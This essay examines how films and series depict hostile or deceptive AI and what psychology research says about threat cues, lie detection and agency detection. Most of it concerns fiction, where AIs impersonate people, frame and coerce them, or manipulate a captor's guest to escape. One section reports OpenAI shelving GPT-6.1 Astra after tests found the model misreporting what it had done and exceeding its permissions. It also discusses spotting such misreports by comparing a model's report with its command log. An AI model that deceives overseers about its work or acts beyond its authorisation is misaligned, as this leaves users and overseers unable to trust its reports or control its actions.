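In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), agent Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise) fights an AI called the Entity, which began as a cyberweapon built to sabotage a Russian submarine. In the opening scene, the submarine's crew fire at an enemy vessel that exists only on their instruments, and their own torpedo sinks them. Later, in Venice, the Entity breaks into the radio channel Hunt's team uses and imitates his colleague Benji. Hunt follows the fake Benji's directions to an assassin, and while he is fighting her, the Entity's deputy, Gabriel, kills Hunt's friend Ilsa.

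These scenes make deception by software easy to follow, because the audience sees the false information, the person who believes it and the result. A CIA director says that whoever controls the Entity "controls the truth". Flicks' *From dread to déjà vu* praises the first film for the idea that nobody could be sure what was true if an AI controlled the world's digital information, and complains that the sequel wastes it. The complaint is mostly fair. The sequel includes some deception, but its main plot, in which the Entity is taking over nuclear arsenals and is three days from being able to launch them, is a much older one.

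Buckmaster, in *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain*, admires the Entity for having no face or other human features. On screens it appears as a swirl of white light with a recurring sound, according to Dark Horizons' *McQuarrie Talks Changing M:I-7's Entity*. Its designers say in Territory Studio's *The Entity* that the image represents an almost incalculable mass of data. But the film also has an ordinary villain, Gabriel, whom Hunt can fight on the roof of a train. Looper's *Mission* treats Gabriel as the main force in the story, because the Entity can't leave cyberspace. Gabriel also supplies a motive, since, as SlashFilm's *Mission* points out, the Entity doesn't seem to care about Hunt, whereas Gabriel once killed a woman who mattered to Hunt and now wants to destroy him.

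The production history leaves some doubt about whether the director, Christopher McQuarrie, invented Gabriel because the heroes can't physically fight software. McQuarrie had already cast one actor as the villain and was replacing him with Esai Morales in 2020 when, by one account, he and his colleagues came up with the Entity. Gizmodo's *Christopher McQuarrie Talks Dead Reckoning’s Timely Villain* dates his first conversations with Cruise about a technological villain to 2018. McQuarrie recalled that they had hesitated, and that he had told Cruise the idea would have been "too intellectual for most people" two or three years before. Both accounts could be true if the filmmakers started with a general worry about technology and developed the Entity later. In that case the human villain may have come before the AI he serves, much as James Cameron apparently imagined his skeleton before Skynet.

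Both films also depend on objects that Hunt can steal. The first is about a key in two pieces, which opens a chamber in the sunken submarine that holds the Entity's source code. In the sequel, Hunt has to dive to the wreck for a module, recover malware from Gabriel in mid-air and join the two together. The Entity, which had been in every network, then flees into a small drive instead of a bunker's mainframe, and Hunt has the drive in his hand by the last scene. Like HAL's memory room, these objects give the software a single location, although having the original code wouldn't by itself stop copies running elsewhere.

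### Other ways to get people to act

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager, David Lightman, dials into a military computer that runs simulations of nuclear war and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer keeps playing and fills the screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, with simulated Soviet missiles. The officers nearly order a real attack in response. The computer needs no helpers because the officers already trust their screens. It is trying to win the game it was programmed to play and isn't hostile, which makes it a better example of a misaligned AI than many film villains.

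In *Eagle Eye* (2008), a Pentagon computer called ARIIA coerces strangers by telephone. It puts money in one man's bank account and weapons in his flat so that the FBI will think he is a terrorist, and it threatens a woman's son. It also controls traffic lights, trains and cranes, so it can help the pair escape the police or punish them when they disobey. Neither knows at first that the voice belongs to a computer. Each carries out a small part of a plan to kill the president and most of the government. An AI might plausibly divide up a plan like this to keep its helpers ignorant of it.

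The third season of *Westworld* (2020) shows a slower, less visible form of control. A system called Rehoboam predicts how people's lives will go, and companies use its predictions to decide whom to hire. Rehoboam predicts that Caleb, a former soldier, will kill himself. Nobody will invest in a man with that future, so he can't get a decent job, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. No one threatens or deceives him in person, and he understands what has happened only when Dolores, a robot who has turned against Rehoboam, shows him his file.

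The AI in *Mrs. Davis* (2023) gains influence over people by being helpful. Most people in the series love it, and they run errands for it in return for praise and virtual wings. Simone, a nun who refuses to use it, can't avoid it because strangers with earpieces walk up to her and repeat its words. The people who act for it are ordinary users who do so willingly because they want to please it, and some of them enjoy it.

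### How the stories make software easier to film

Stories like these often use four devices: a human deputy for the hero to fight, an object or place to reach, a countdown, and a late turn to robots or drones. These devices are so familiar that they can seem more universal than they are.

| Title | Deputy to fight | Object or place to reach | Countdown | Late robots or drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
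| *Colossus* | No | No, the computer is out of reach | Briefly, while missiles are in flight | No |
| *WarGames* | No | NORAD, but switching the computer off won't help | Yes | No |
| *Eagle Eye* | No | The computer under the Pentagon | Yes | An armed drone |
| *Person of Interest* | Greer and his operatives | The case that holds the Machine | Yes, in the finale | No |
| The two Entity films | Gabriel | Key, module and drive | Yes | No |
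| *Westworld*, season 3 | Serac, Rehoboam's owner | Rehoboam itself | No single one | Robots throughout |
| *Mrs. Davis* | No | The Holy Grail | No single one | No |

A physical object that the characters must reach is one of the most common devices in these stories, and *WarGames* handles it unusually well. The characters reach the room with the computer in it but daren't switch it off, because its silence would signal to the missile silos that the enemy had destroyed NORAD, and they would launch. David has the computer play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. *Mrs. Davis* makes fun of the convention by making the object the Holy Grail. The AI asks Simone to find it and promises to shut itself down if she succeeds.

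*Eagle Eye* is the only one of these titles that clearly turns to a robot late in the story, when ARIIA sends an armed drone after the heroes. *Westworld* doesn't count because it was about robots from its first episode. Other films do this too, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with HAL's pod, and *Demon Seed*, with its machines. But several writers did not use a robot this way, so a plot about software doesn't have to end with a machine chasing someone.

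The AIs' human deputies are the hardest to judge for accuracy. Ord and others warn about AI that acts through people, so Greer and Gabriel are more accurate than a steel skeleton, but the deputies are unusually devoted. Greer dies for Samaritan, and in *The Final Reckoning*, after Gabriel has lost his position, members of a doomsday cult are willing to die for the Entity. An AI would probably find it easier to use people like Thornhill's typists, who don't know whom they work for, but they would make weak opponents for a hero. Serac is a partial exception. He looks like a rich man who owns a powerful computer until the last episode of the season, when he admits that Rehoboam has been telling him what to say.

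### Do audiences prefer robots?

Writers have imagined plenty of AI without a humanoid body. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with seven Japanese science fiction experts to collect 115 fictional AI systems. They scored each system on features such as human shape, language and connection to networks, then grouped similar ones statistically. The largest group contained 46 humanlike systems. Another 25, including Skynet, worked as infrastructure, and all of these dated from 1970 or later. From 1996 onwards, infrastructure outnumbered humanlike AI by 11 to 7, though the paper's text and table disagree about how many works fall in each period.

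Some of these infrastructure systems also had a human front. The group averaged 0.43 for human shape on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.89 for the humanlike group. Lacia, an infrastructure system in the novel *Beatless*, reaches people through a humanoid body, a more literal version of the role Gabriel plays for the Entity.

The collection can't show what most people read or watch. Only seven of its 115 AIs first appeared in films, and 93 came from novels. The experts also looked for variety and kept only the original when several AIs were alike, so a hundred copies of the same killer robot would count once. That is sensible for a map of ideas, but it means the collection can't be used to measure how common each idea is.

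Ticket sales are a more direct sign of what audiences want, but they show no clear advantage for films with robots or films with bodiless AI. *Colossus* cost $2 million and took only $308,828 in the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked in 1970, but that figure is incomplete, and the studio first released the film in a single New York cinema without publicity. *WarGames* took $124.6 million, while *The Terminator*, a year later, took about $78 million. But *WarGames* cost $12 million, nearly twice as much as *The Terminator*, so the robot film earned slightly more for each dollar spent. Even with a famous robot, *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) made only about $261 million, less than half of what either Entity film took.

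*Mission: Impossible* allows a slightly better comparison, because the star and the style stay much the same while the villain changes. *Ghost Protocol* (2011) and *Rogue Nation* (2015), which have human villains, took $694.7 million and $710.9 million. The two Entity films, *Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning*, took $571.1 million and $598.8 million, despite higher ticket prices and much bigger budgets. Audiences may have found the Entity less exciting, but the pandemic had also changed cinema-going habits, and *Dead Reckoning* opened nine days before *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*. In exit polls, audiences gave *The Final Reckoning* an average grade of A–.

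Several critics disliked the amount of explanation in the first hour of *The Final Reckoning*. This may be partly because of the AI, since an opponent that nobody can see probably needs more explaining than one with a gun. But the film was also trying to tie up the plots of seven earlier ones.

Television ratings are just as hard to interpret. *Person of Interest* averaged about 16 million viewers in its second season and about 6 million in its fifth, by which time the war between the two AIs had become the main story. CBS had also moved the show to different evenings, and reviews improved over the same period, so the AI story may not explain the decline. CBS ended the show mainly because Warner Bros. owned it and received much of the advertising revenue. *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, which featured killer robots every week, lasted only 31 episodes on another network.

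With so few titles, one star or one bad release date can outweigh any effect of the villain. The titles also aren't fully independent, because Nolan co-created *Westworld* as well as *Person of Interest*. And they include only projects that someone agreed to pay for. If producers turn down most scripts about bodiless AI and film only the most promising, the ones that get made will make the idea look more popular than it is. A fairer comparison would account for budgets and release dates across hundreds of films, or use an experiment in which viewers chose between trailers for the same story with and without a robot.

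## Experiments on signs of hostility, and why a deceptive AI is hard to show

Film-makers use a few signs to show viewers that a machine is dangerous. The Cylons, robot soldiers in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (1978), wear polished armour, and a red light sweeps from side to side where their eyes should be. The T-800, the steel skeleton in *The Terminator*, also has red eyes, and its teeth are always exposed because it has no lips. In *Tron* (1982), which takes place inside a computer, the heroes' costumes glow blue and those of the soldiers hunting them glow red. When a central computer takes control of the household robots in *I, Robot* (2004), a red light comes on in their chests.

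None of these signs is reliable, even on screen. Glen A. Larson, who created *Battlestar Galactica*, put nearly the same sweeping red light on KITT, the talking car who is the hero's partner in *Knight Rider* (1982). In *Terminator 2* another T-800, with the same red eyes under its skin, protects the boy John Connor. The signs may work because people already react to certain shapes and colours, or because viewers have learned them from earlier films. Psychologists have tested some of these reactions, but mostly with triangles, abstract patterns and photographs of human faces rather than robots.

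### Triangles and sharp corners

An angry person's eyebrows come down towards the nose and form a V. *The shape of threat* (Larson, Aronoff and Stearns, 2007) tested whether the V has an effect without the face, using a visual search task in which people look for the odd one out among similar shapes. Participants found a downward-pointing triangle among upward-pointing ones faster than the reverse. In some conditions they were also slower to respond to a display full of Vs, as if they had trouble looking away.

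A shape can be easy to find without seeming hostile, so Watson, Blagrove and colleagues (2012), in *Negative triangles*, used a different test. They first had 30 people rate triangles from −3 (bad, cruel, unfriendly) to +3. Triangles pointing down averaged −0.6, those pointing sideways 0.4 and those pointing up 0.9. Then 16 students judged whether a simple drawn face was positive or negative while ignoring a shape on either side of it. Downward triangles made no reliable difference. The researchers then made the triangles bigger, moved them closer to a smaller face and tested 16 more students. Downward triangles now slowed responses to positive faces and sped up responses to negative ones. If the triangles had only drawn attention, they should have slowed both, so the result favours an emotional explanation. However, it comes from 16 people, and the researchers had strengthened the set-up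 after their first attempt mostly failed.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Visual Search for Wines with a Triangle on the Label*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2017) had 24 students look for the odd bottle out in a virtual supermarket. The students found a downward triangle 371 milliseconds faster than an upward one in the first half of the session, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, but the advantage disappeared in the second half. When 24 new students searched two shelves, the advantage appeared only on the top shelf, and only when they picked out the bottle, not when they decided which shelf it was on. In *Affective Priming by Simple Geometric Shapes*, people saw a circle or a downward triangle just before they judged a face or a word. The shape changed their brain responses but had no reliable effect on their answers.

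Zhao and colleagues doubt that threat explains their result, because the students didn't rate the bottles with downward triangles as any less pleasant. They suggest that a triangle standing on its point catches the eye because it looks about to fall over. Elisabeth Blagrove, one of the researchers behind the face experiments, suggested in a University of Warwick press release that people might connect the shape with negative faces because cartoon villains often have eyebrows that come to a point in the middle. If she is right, the experiments partly measure what cartoons have taught people, so they can't also explain why cartoonists chose the shape.

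Researchers have studied sharp corners more thoroughly. In 2006 Moshe Bar and Maital Neta showed people pairs of everyday objects and meaningless patterns that differed only in how curved they were. *Do observers like curvature or do they dislike angularity?* reports that people preferred the curved versions to both the sharp ones and objects that mixed curves and corners. Bar and Neta proposed that people dislike sharp contours because dangerous things tend to have them. In a later brain-scanning study, they found that angular objects produced more activity in the amygdala, a region involved in responses to threat.

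*How universal is preference for visual curvature?* (Chuquichambi, Vartanian and colleagues, 2022) combined 61 studies with 11,023 participants and found an average preference for curves of 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a curved item would be higher than one of an angular item about 61 per cent of the time. The preference was stronger when people saw the item only briefly (0.75) than when they could look for as long as they liked (0.32). It was 0.42 for real objects, but people showed no reliable preference for curved rooms and buildings, or for curved logos and lettering.

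These figures suggest that people would like a spiky robot slightly less at first glance, but they don't show that anyone would be afraid of it. *Comparing Angular and Curved Shapes in Terms of Implicit Associations* offers an alternative to the threat explanation, that people simply like curves. In that case an angular robot would be less pleasing without being more frightening. A film-maker can also overcome such a small preference by other means. The Cylons' helmets are fairly round, but viewers still don't see the Cylons as friendly.

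### Red and angry faces

Blood rushes to an angry person's face, so a redder face could be a useful clue to anger. Young and colleagues reported in 2013 that a red background also helped people recognise angry faces. But Peromaa and Olkkonen (2019), in *Red color facilitates the detection of facial anger*, point out that several experiments on red backgrounds compared only two colours. Participants may guess the purpose of such an experiment, and red may have an effect because it is vivid rather than because of its hue.

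Peromaa and Olkkonen used more colours, controlled them carefully and measured how much difference red made. They blended photographs of neutral and angry faces in steps from 0 to 100 per cent angry, showed each for half a second and asked whether the person was angry. When the face was strongly reddened, the 20 people in the analysis began to see anger about 4 percentage points earlier. This shift was small compared with the differences between participants, whose thresholds for an ordinary face ranged from 20 to 62 per cent.

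Their first test of background colour found no effect of red, though green made people slightly less likely to see anger. They suspected that the coloured squares behind the faces were distracting people more than the grey one did, so they darkened the rest of the screen and tested a new group. Red then lowered the threshold by 3 to 4 points, and the effect of green disappeared. Peromaa and Olkkonen concluded that red helps people see anger, but they doubted that such a small effect matters in practice. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of many such experiments, found fairly consistent effects of facial colour on judgements of emotion, along with some null results.

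Buechner, Maier and colleagues (2014), in *Red*, found that red drew attention to human faces, whether angry or happy, but not to non-human faces. If that holds for robots, a robot's red eyes wouldn't affect viewers the way a flushed human face does. Viewers might still read the colour as a warning, but they would have learned that meaning, as they did with brake lights and stop signs.

The effect of a robot's teeth depends even more on context, because people show their teeth both when they laugh and when they snarl. In the *Terminator* films, the skeleton's grin probably frightens people because it belongs to a skull that is chasing someone. To separate the effects of these features, researchers could show people the same robot, moving the same way, with red or blue eyes, rounded or sharp edges, and a covered or uncovered jaw.

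### How well people spot a liar

Red eyes show the audience that a machine is hostile, but a deceiver succeeds only by seeming harmless. Yet according to the communication researcher Levine (2018), people across cultures and religions think liars give themselves away, for example by avoiding eye contact.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies.

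An accuracy of 54 per cent would be even less useful in ordinary life, where most statements are probably true. Suppose someone hears 100 statements, 10 of them lies. At these rates, the listener would identify about 5 of the lies but mistake about 35 true statements for lies, so only one accusation in eight would be right. The listener would make about 40 errors in total, compared with 10 for someone who believed every statement.

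There also doesn't seem to be a small group of unusually good human lie detectors whom a film could plausibly cast as its hero. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that when Bond and DePaulo went on to examine individual scores, the best was about 75 per cent, no higher than the best score luck would produce among so many people. Judges with relevant professional experience did no better than the others.

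People may be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because the signs are weak. Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) and concluded that weak signs were mainly to blame. An earlier analysis of 158 possible signs had found that most had no link with lying and the rest were generally only weakly linked. Hartwig and Bond also found that people tend to suspect those who seem incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59. People would therefore tend to suspect a nervous but honest person more than a smooth, capable machine that was lying.

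All this research is about people lying to people. A robot might give itself away in its own way, such as with a badly timed smile, but nobody should expect its face to reveal more than a human liar's. An AI that communicates in text has no face to watch.

### The T-1000 as a policeman

A director who wants to show a deceiver has to decide whether to warn the audience. Viewers who are warned can fear for the victim, but they see a deception that wouldn't fool them. Without a warning, viewers are deceived themselves, but until the truth comes out they see an apparently trustworthy character and have no sign that the film is about deception.

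In *Terminator 2*, James Cameron does both with the T-1000, the liquid-metal robot played by Robert Patrick. Sarah Connor explains in the opening narration that Skynet has sent a killer and the resistance has sent a protector, without identifying either. Schwarzenegger's robot attacks a bar full of bikers and takes one man's clothes. Patrick's is slimmer, wears a police uniform and asks politely for John. Anyone who remembers the first film will expect Schwarzenegger's robot to be the killer. Cameron reveals that it is the protector only when both robots find John in a corridor behind a shopping arcade and Schwarzenegger's tells him to get down. The trailers had already revealed this to many viewers in 1991.

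The T-1000 has almost none of the usual signs of a hostile machine. Its eyes are an ordinary colour, its mouth is usually closed, and strangers help it because of its uniform. After the corridor scene, though, Cameron shows the audience that it is a machine: gunshots leave silver craters in its chest, and its arms turn into blades.

In the film's best scene about detecting lies, John phones his foster mother, Janelle, and notices that she is being unusually nice. The protector takes the phone, imitates John's voice and asks what is wrong with Wolfie, though the dog's name is Max. The voice answers that Wolfie is fine, so the protector knows that Janelle is dead and the T-1000 has taken her place. John's suspicion depends on her manner and could have been wrong. The question about the dog works because the protector can check the answer.

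### Ava in *Ex Machina*

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Caleb, a young programmer, spends a week at the remote house of his employer, Nathan, who asks him to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Ava has a woman's face and hands, but its arms and waist are partly transparent. Caleb and the audience can see that it is a machine, but seeing the machinery doesn't help them work out what Ava intends.

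Garland even uses red, the usual warning colour, misleadingly. During power cuts the room turns red, Nathan's cameras shut off, and Ava tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. The advice is good, since Nathan is lying to Caleb about why Caleb is there. But Ava causes the power cuts, and it warns Caleb because it needs his help to escape.

The film also reverses the usual lie-detection scene. Ava tells Caleb it will know if he lies, then asks for his favourite colour. He says red, Ava calls this a lie, and he admits that he doesn't really have one. Ava says it can read the small movements of his face, which would make it far better at detecting lies than the people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. Caleb can't read Ava this way, so when Nathan warns him that Ava may only be pretending to like him, watching Ava more closely doesn't settle the question.

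Nathan learns of the escape plan from a battery-powered camera he hid, which keeps recording when the power fails. He is too late to stop it, because Caleb has already changed the door locks. Ava gets out, Nathan is stabbed to death, and Ava leaves Caleb locked in the house.

Most of the film stays close to Caleb, so a first-time viewer is likely to be fooled along with him. This shows what trusting a deceptive AI might be like better than a red-eyed robot could. The drawback is that viewers disagree about whether Ava ever cared for Caleb, and many will sympathize with a prisoner's motive for deceiving her jailer's guest. Someone could reasonably leave the cinema thinking that the film was about Nathan's cruelty.

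### GPT-6.1 Astra and the record of its actions

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more of what the company called deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on how it reported its work to users.

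This kind of deception is a mismatch between two pieces of text. Suppose a company asks an agent to correct a spreadsheet and test the result. The agent reports that it ran every test, but the software's automatic log of commands contains no tests. Each text looks normal on its own, so someone has to compare them, much as the protector compares the answer about Wolfie with what John has told it.

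A false report isn't enough to prove deception in Bengio and colleagues' sense, since a model can also misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did. Researchers can look for a pattern in the false reports. If they came from confusion, the model should sometimes claim to have failed at tasks it had completed. If nearly all of them made its work look better than it was, deception would be a more plausible explanation, though careless training could produce the same pattern without anything like a plan.

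The published accounts of Astra don't give enough detail to settle this. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't name. Most of the coverage repeats what Jain told the *Wall Street Journal*, although Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) credits the *New York Times*. Several articles together therefore provide little more evidence than one interview. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent results that led it to give up a product launch.

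Journalists described the same findings in different words. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that was less reliable at explaining what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) uses language that would also suit Ava. But the photograph above Gangwar's article shows a phone with the ChatGPT logo, which identifies the company's product without suggesting that anything is wrong. A red-eyed robot would have suggested danger, but from an openly hostile machine that nobody would trust with office work. An illustrator could instead show the agent's report beside the log that contradicts it, but readers would have to read both to see the deception.

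## Experiments on how faces, eyes and movement make machines seem to have goals

Movement alone can make an object seem hostile, even if it has no red eyes, teeth or face. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film about two and a half minutes long. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by photographing cardboard cutouts one small movement at a time.

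### What people saw in the triangles

The first group, 34 undergraduate women, only had to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

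Heider and Simmel asked another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and describe their characters. All but one called the large triangle something like aggressive, bad-tempered or a bully. Even women who thought the smaller shapes had provoked it by teasing usually described it this way. Heider and Simmel suggested this was because it keeps hitting the small triangle until the small triangle stops moving. When they played the film backwards to 44 more women, all but two still described human actions, but the stories varied much more and included one about a prisoner escaping from his executioner.

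Heider and Simmel planned their film as a series of fights, chases and escapes, so it can't show that people see intentions in everything that moves. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) repeat this objection in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* and conclude only that people readily treat shapes as agents when the shapes show signs of intention.

A better test compares different kinds of movement. In *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (2019), Maij, van Schie and van Elk had 37 people watch short films of moving shapes and decide whether the movement was intentional. The participants saw intention in 96 per cent of the films with purposeful movement, 55 per cent of those with random movement and 10 per cent of those with mechanical movement. The figure for random movement probably includes many guesses, because the participants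 had to answer one way or the other.

A machine can move without seeming to want anything, as the factory robots in *The Terminator* do. The T-800 does seem to want something, partly because it follows Sarah Connor wherever she goes, much as the large triangle follows the two smaller shapes in Heider and Simmel's animation.

Children too young to have learned this response from science fiction react to some of the same patterns. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds expected coloured dots on a screen to pursue goals and were surprised when the dots didn't.

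### Movement at human speed

In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) proposed that people attribute more of a mind to things that move at about the speed of a person. In their first study, 240 people rated animals, plants and a rock. The further something's speed seemed to be from a human's, the less of a mind people thought it had. But animals differ in many ways besides speed, so the researchers then showed 63 students films of robots, action figures and a simple animation, each at a slow, medium or fast speed. The students rated them as most conscious, intelligent and intentional at the medium speed, which was close to a human's, and least so at the fast speed. The researchers suggested that very fast robots looked automated.

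In another of their studies, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob that ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle as it oozed down a street. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the people in the background moved at its pace, much faster or much slower. Students thought the blob had more of a mind when the people matched its pace. The effect was small and only just reached statistical significance. If the effect is real, people judge a thing's speed against that of the humans around it.

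One of the three researchers later helped cast doubt on what the bias means. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, found that viewers make more positive and fewer negative judgements about people who move at an average speed. They suggested that viewers may simply think better of such people, without attributing more of a mind to them.

If the bias extends to software, people will tend to underestimate how purposeful software is. An AI agent that does in a millisecond what would take a clerk ten seconds is working 10,000 times faster than the clerk, whereas the fastest films in the robot study ran at eight times the medium speed. The clerk might well take the result for a glitch. An agent that moved a little money every month for a year would act too slowly for anyone to notice. This is an extrapolation, because the studies used visible movement, while people cheated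 by software usually see only the outcome, such as a wrong balance.

Film-makers can avoid the difficulty by slowing the machine down. Skynet decides in a microsecond, but its robot walks and drives about as fast as the people it chases. Many real chatbots also display their answers a few words at a time, at roughly reading speed.

### A cheap mistake and an expensive one

Agency detection is the mental process of judging that something acts on purpose. In the 1990s the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that people do this too readily because other humans matter so much to us that we use them as our model for everything else. The psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea to animals and other agents, and proposed that evolution had given us a hypersensitive agency detection device. Both wanted to explain belief in gods and spirits.

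Maij and colleagues explain the evolutionary argument by comparing two errors. Someone who hears a branch break in a dark forest can fail to notice a predator or run when there is none. The first error may be fatal, while the second wastes a little energy.

Suppose, for example, that a person loses 1,000 units if caught by a predator and 5 units by running, which always works. If *p* is the probability that a predator made the noise, ignoring it loses 1,000 × *p* units on average, so running is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.5 per cent. If the probability is 1 per cent, someone who ignores 100 such noises can expect to lose 1,000 units, while someone who runs from all of them loses 500, even though about 99 of the noises are false alarms.

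Whether running is better depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. If predators cause only one noise in 1,000, ignoring each noise leads to an average loss of 1 unit, and running wastes energy. If the animals are less dangerous, so that being caught means a loss of only 200 units, staying put is also better at a probability of 1 per cent. If this argument is right, people should detect more agents that aren't there when they feel threatened, because missing a real one would then do more harm.

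The calculation also doesn't establish the conclusion that Barrett needs. It shows when running is the better choice, but a person can run while thinking that the noise was probably the wind. The device can explain belief in spirits only if evolution made people cautious by making them perceive agents, rather than by making them jumpy.

### Looking for people who aren't there

Maij and colleagues tested the prediction about threat in six experiments with 233 people in total. They tried to frighten participants with unpleasant pictures, horror music or a virtual-reality walk through a dark basement, then asked them to detect human movement among distracting dots, voices in white noise, or intention in moving shapes. None of the frightening conditions made people more likely to detect an agent that wasn't there. In the tasks with dots and voices, people generally leaned towards answering that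 nobody was there, which is the opposite of what a hypersensitive device should produce.

The basement experiment is the strongest evidence against the prediction, because the virtual basement made its 31 participants clearly more anxious than a virtual desert did, yet they did not hear more imaginary voices there. The music was less frightening, and it didn't make people see intention in the shapes more often. But when the shapes did move purposefully, people rated their intentions as more negative, at 7.0 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.6 for the control music. A film score might similarly make a robot that already seems to be pursuing someone appear more hostile.

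A weakness of these experiments is that people's fear had nothing to do with the agents they were looking for. Szymanek and colleagues tried to correct this by sending 199 people into an empty, foggy virtual forest for five minutes and asking them to press a button whenever they noticed one of the "beings" said to live there. Half the instructions described the beings as hostile and half as neutral, without changing how many beings people should expect.

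People who expected hostile beings pressed the button 4.9 times on average, and the others 3.1 times. But individuals varied so much that the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060), and a further test couldn't rule out a meaningful effect, so the result is inconclusive. More anxious people pressed the button more often, though thinking that something was following them could have caused the anxiety.

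Szymanek and colleagues were also interested in a rival theory by the psychologist Marc Andersen. He argues that the brain detects agents by combining what it expects with what it senses, rather than by using a special device. On his account, expectation counts for more when the senses are unreliable, as in fog. In an earlier study set in a virtual forest, Andersen and his colleagues found that people who expected more beings reported more of them.

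The participants' descriptions fit the idea that expectation matters. Some mistook their own footsteps for someone else's. One person in the hostile group described a "slenderman", a faceless monster from internet horror stories, while someone in the neutral group imagined forest fairies, even though they had heard similar noises. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous might similarly imagine a metal skeleton, although this experiment did not involve AI.

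Other research does connect harm with agents, including unseen ones. In *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs*, Mao, Zeng and colleagues gave Chinese participants threatening information about the monkeypox virus. They concluded that hypersensitive agency detection helped explain the link between feeling threatened and believing that another group was conspiring. Their statistical method can't exclude other explanations for the link, but people who believe a conspiracy theory are clearly attributing harm to hidden planners.

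Maij and colleagues cite an experiment by Morewedge that is closer to the problem of bodiless AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money and the other accepts or refuses. People who got bad outcomes were more likely to believe the other player was a human rather than a computer. If this also happens outside the laboratory, someone cheated by an AI agent may look for a human culprit.

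### Faces, and pictures of eyes

People also see faces in clouds, the fronts of cars and random patterns. According to Maij and colleagues, participants in some experiments reported a face in 30 to 40 per cent of images that contained only visual noise. Such experiments ask people to look for something, which makes false reports more likely. But a designer can probably make people see a face in a machine with little more than two lights and a slot.

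*The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of highly realistic humanoid robots. People were much more likely to think that a robot could act independently and feel emotions if it had eyes.

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors affect when people treat things as human. One is how easily the thing brings knowledge about humans to mind, as a robot with a face does. The other two depend more on the observer. People are more inclined to humanise a thing when they need to explain and predict its behaviour, and when they are lonely.

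People can feel a need to explain the behavior of almost any machine. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car that seems to have a mind of its own because it lurches forward when the driver brakes. Unpredictable software could have the same effect without a face. The theory therefore suggests that a machine can seem human because it has a humanoid body or because its program is confusing or companionable.

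Eyes may also make people feel watched, which matters for films such as *2001* that show an AI as a lens. In 2006 Melissa Bateson and two colleagues at Newcastle University put a picture above the price list for a self-service coffee station, where staff paid by dropping money into a box. The picture alternated weekly between flowers and human eyes. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

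This result comes from only ten weeks in one coffee room. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined many later experiments in two meta-analyses and found no reliable evidence that pictures of eyes make people more generous. In 2019 Keith Dear and colleagues combined experiments on antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, and found that eyes reduced it by about a third. Both findings could be right if eyes discourage people from breaking rules but don't make them more generous. Journals may also have been more willing to publish studies in which the eyes had an effect.

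Most of this research used pictures of human or humanlike eyes, so it gives little evidence about how people react to HAL's red lens. People may feel watched by a lens simply because they know cameras record things.

### Minds inferred from conversation

People will attribute a mind even to a chatbot, which has no face and doesn't move. In a survey published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and about two thirds thought it might have at least some conscious experience. People who used it more tended to attribute more conscious experience to it. The survey concerned an early version of ChatGPT, so we can't infer from it what people think of the systems of 2026, but people were already attributing minds to chatbots before AI agents were common.

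People can see signs of a mind even in less impressive systems. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a study in which online participants watched short videos of the language model GPT-3, the voice assistant Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner, and perceived some degree of consciousness in each. The paper also uses a distinction psychologists often make between agency, which includes mental capacities such as planning and self-control, and experience, which includes feelings such as pain and hunger. People generally attribute more agency than experience to AI.

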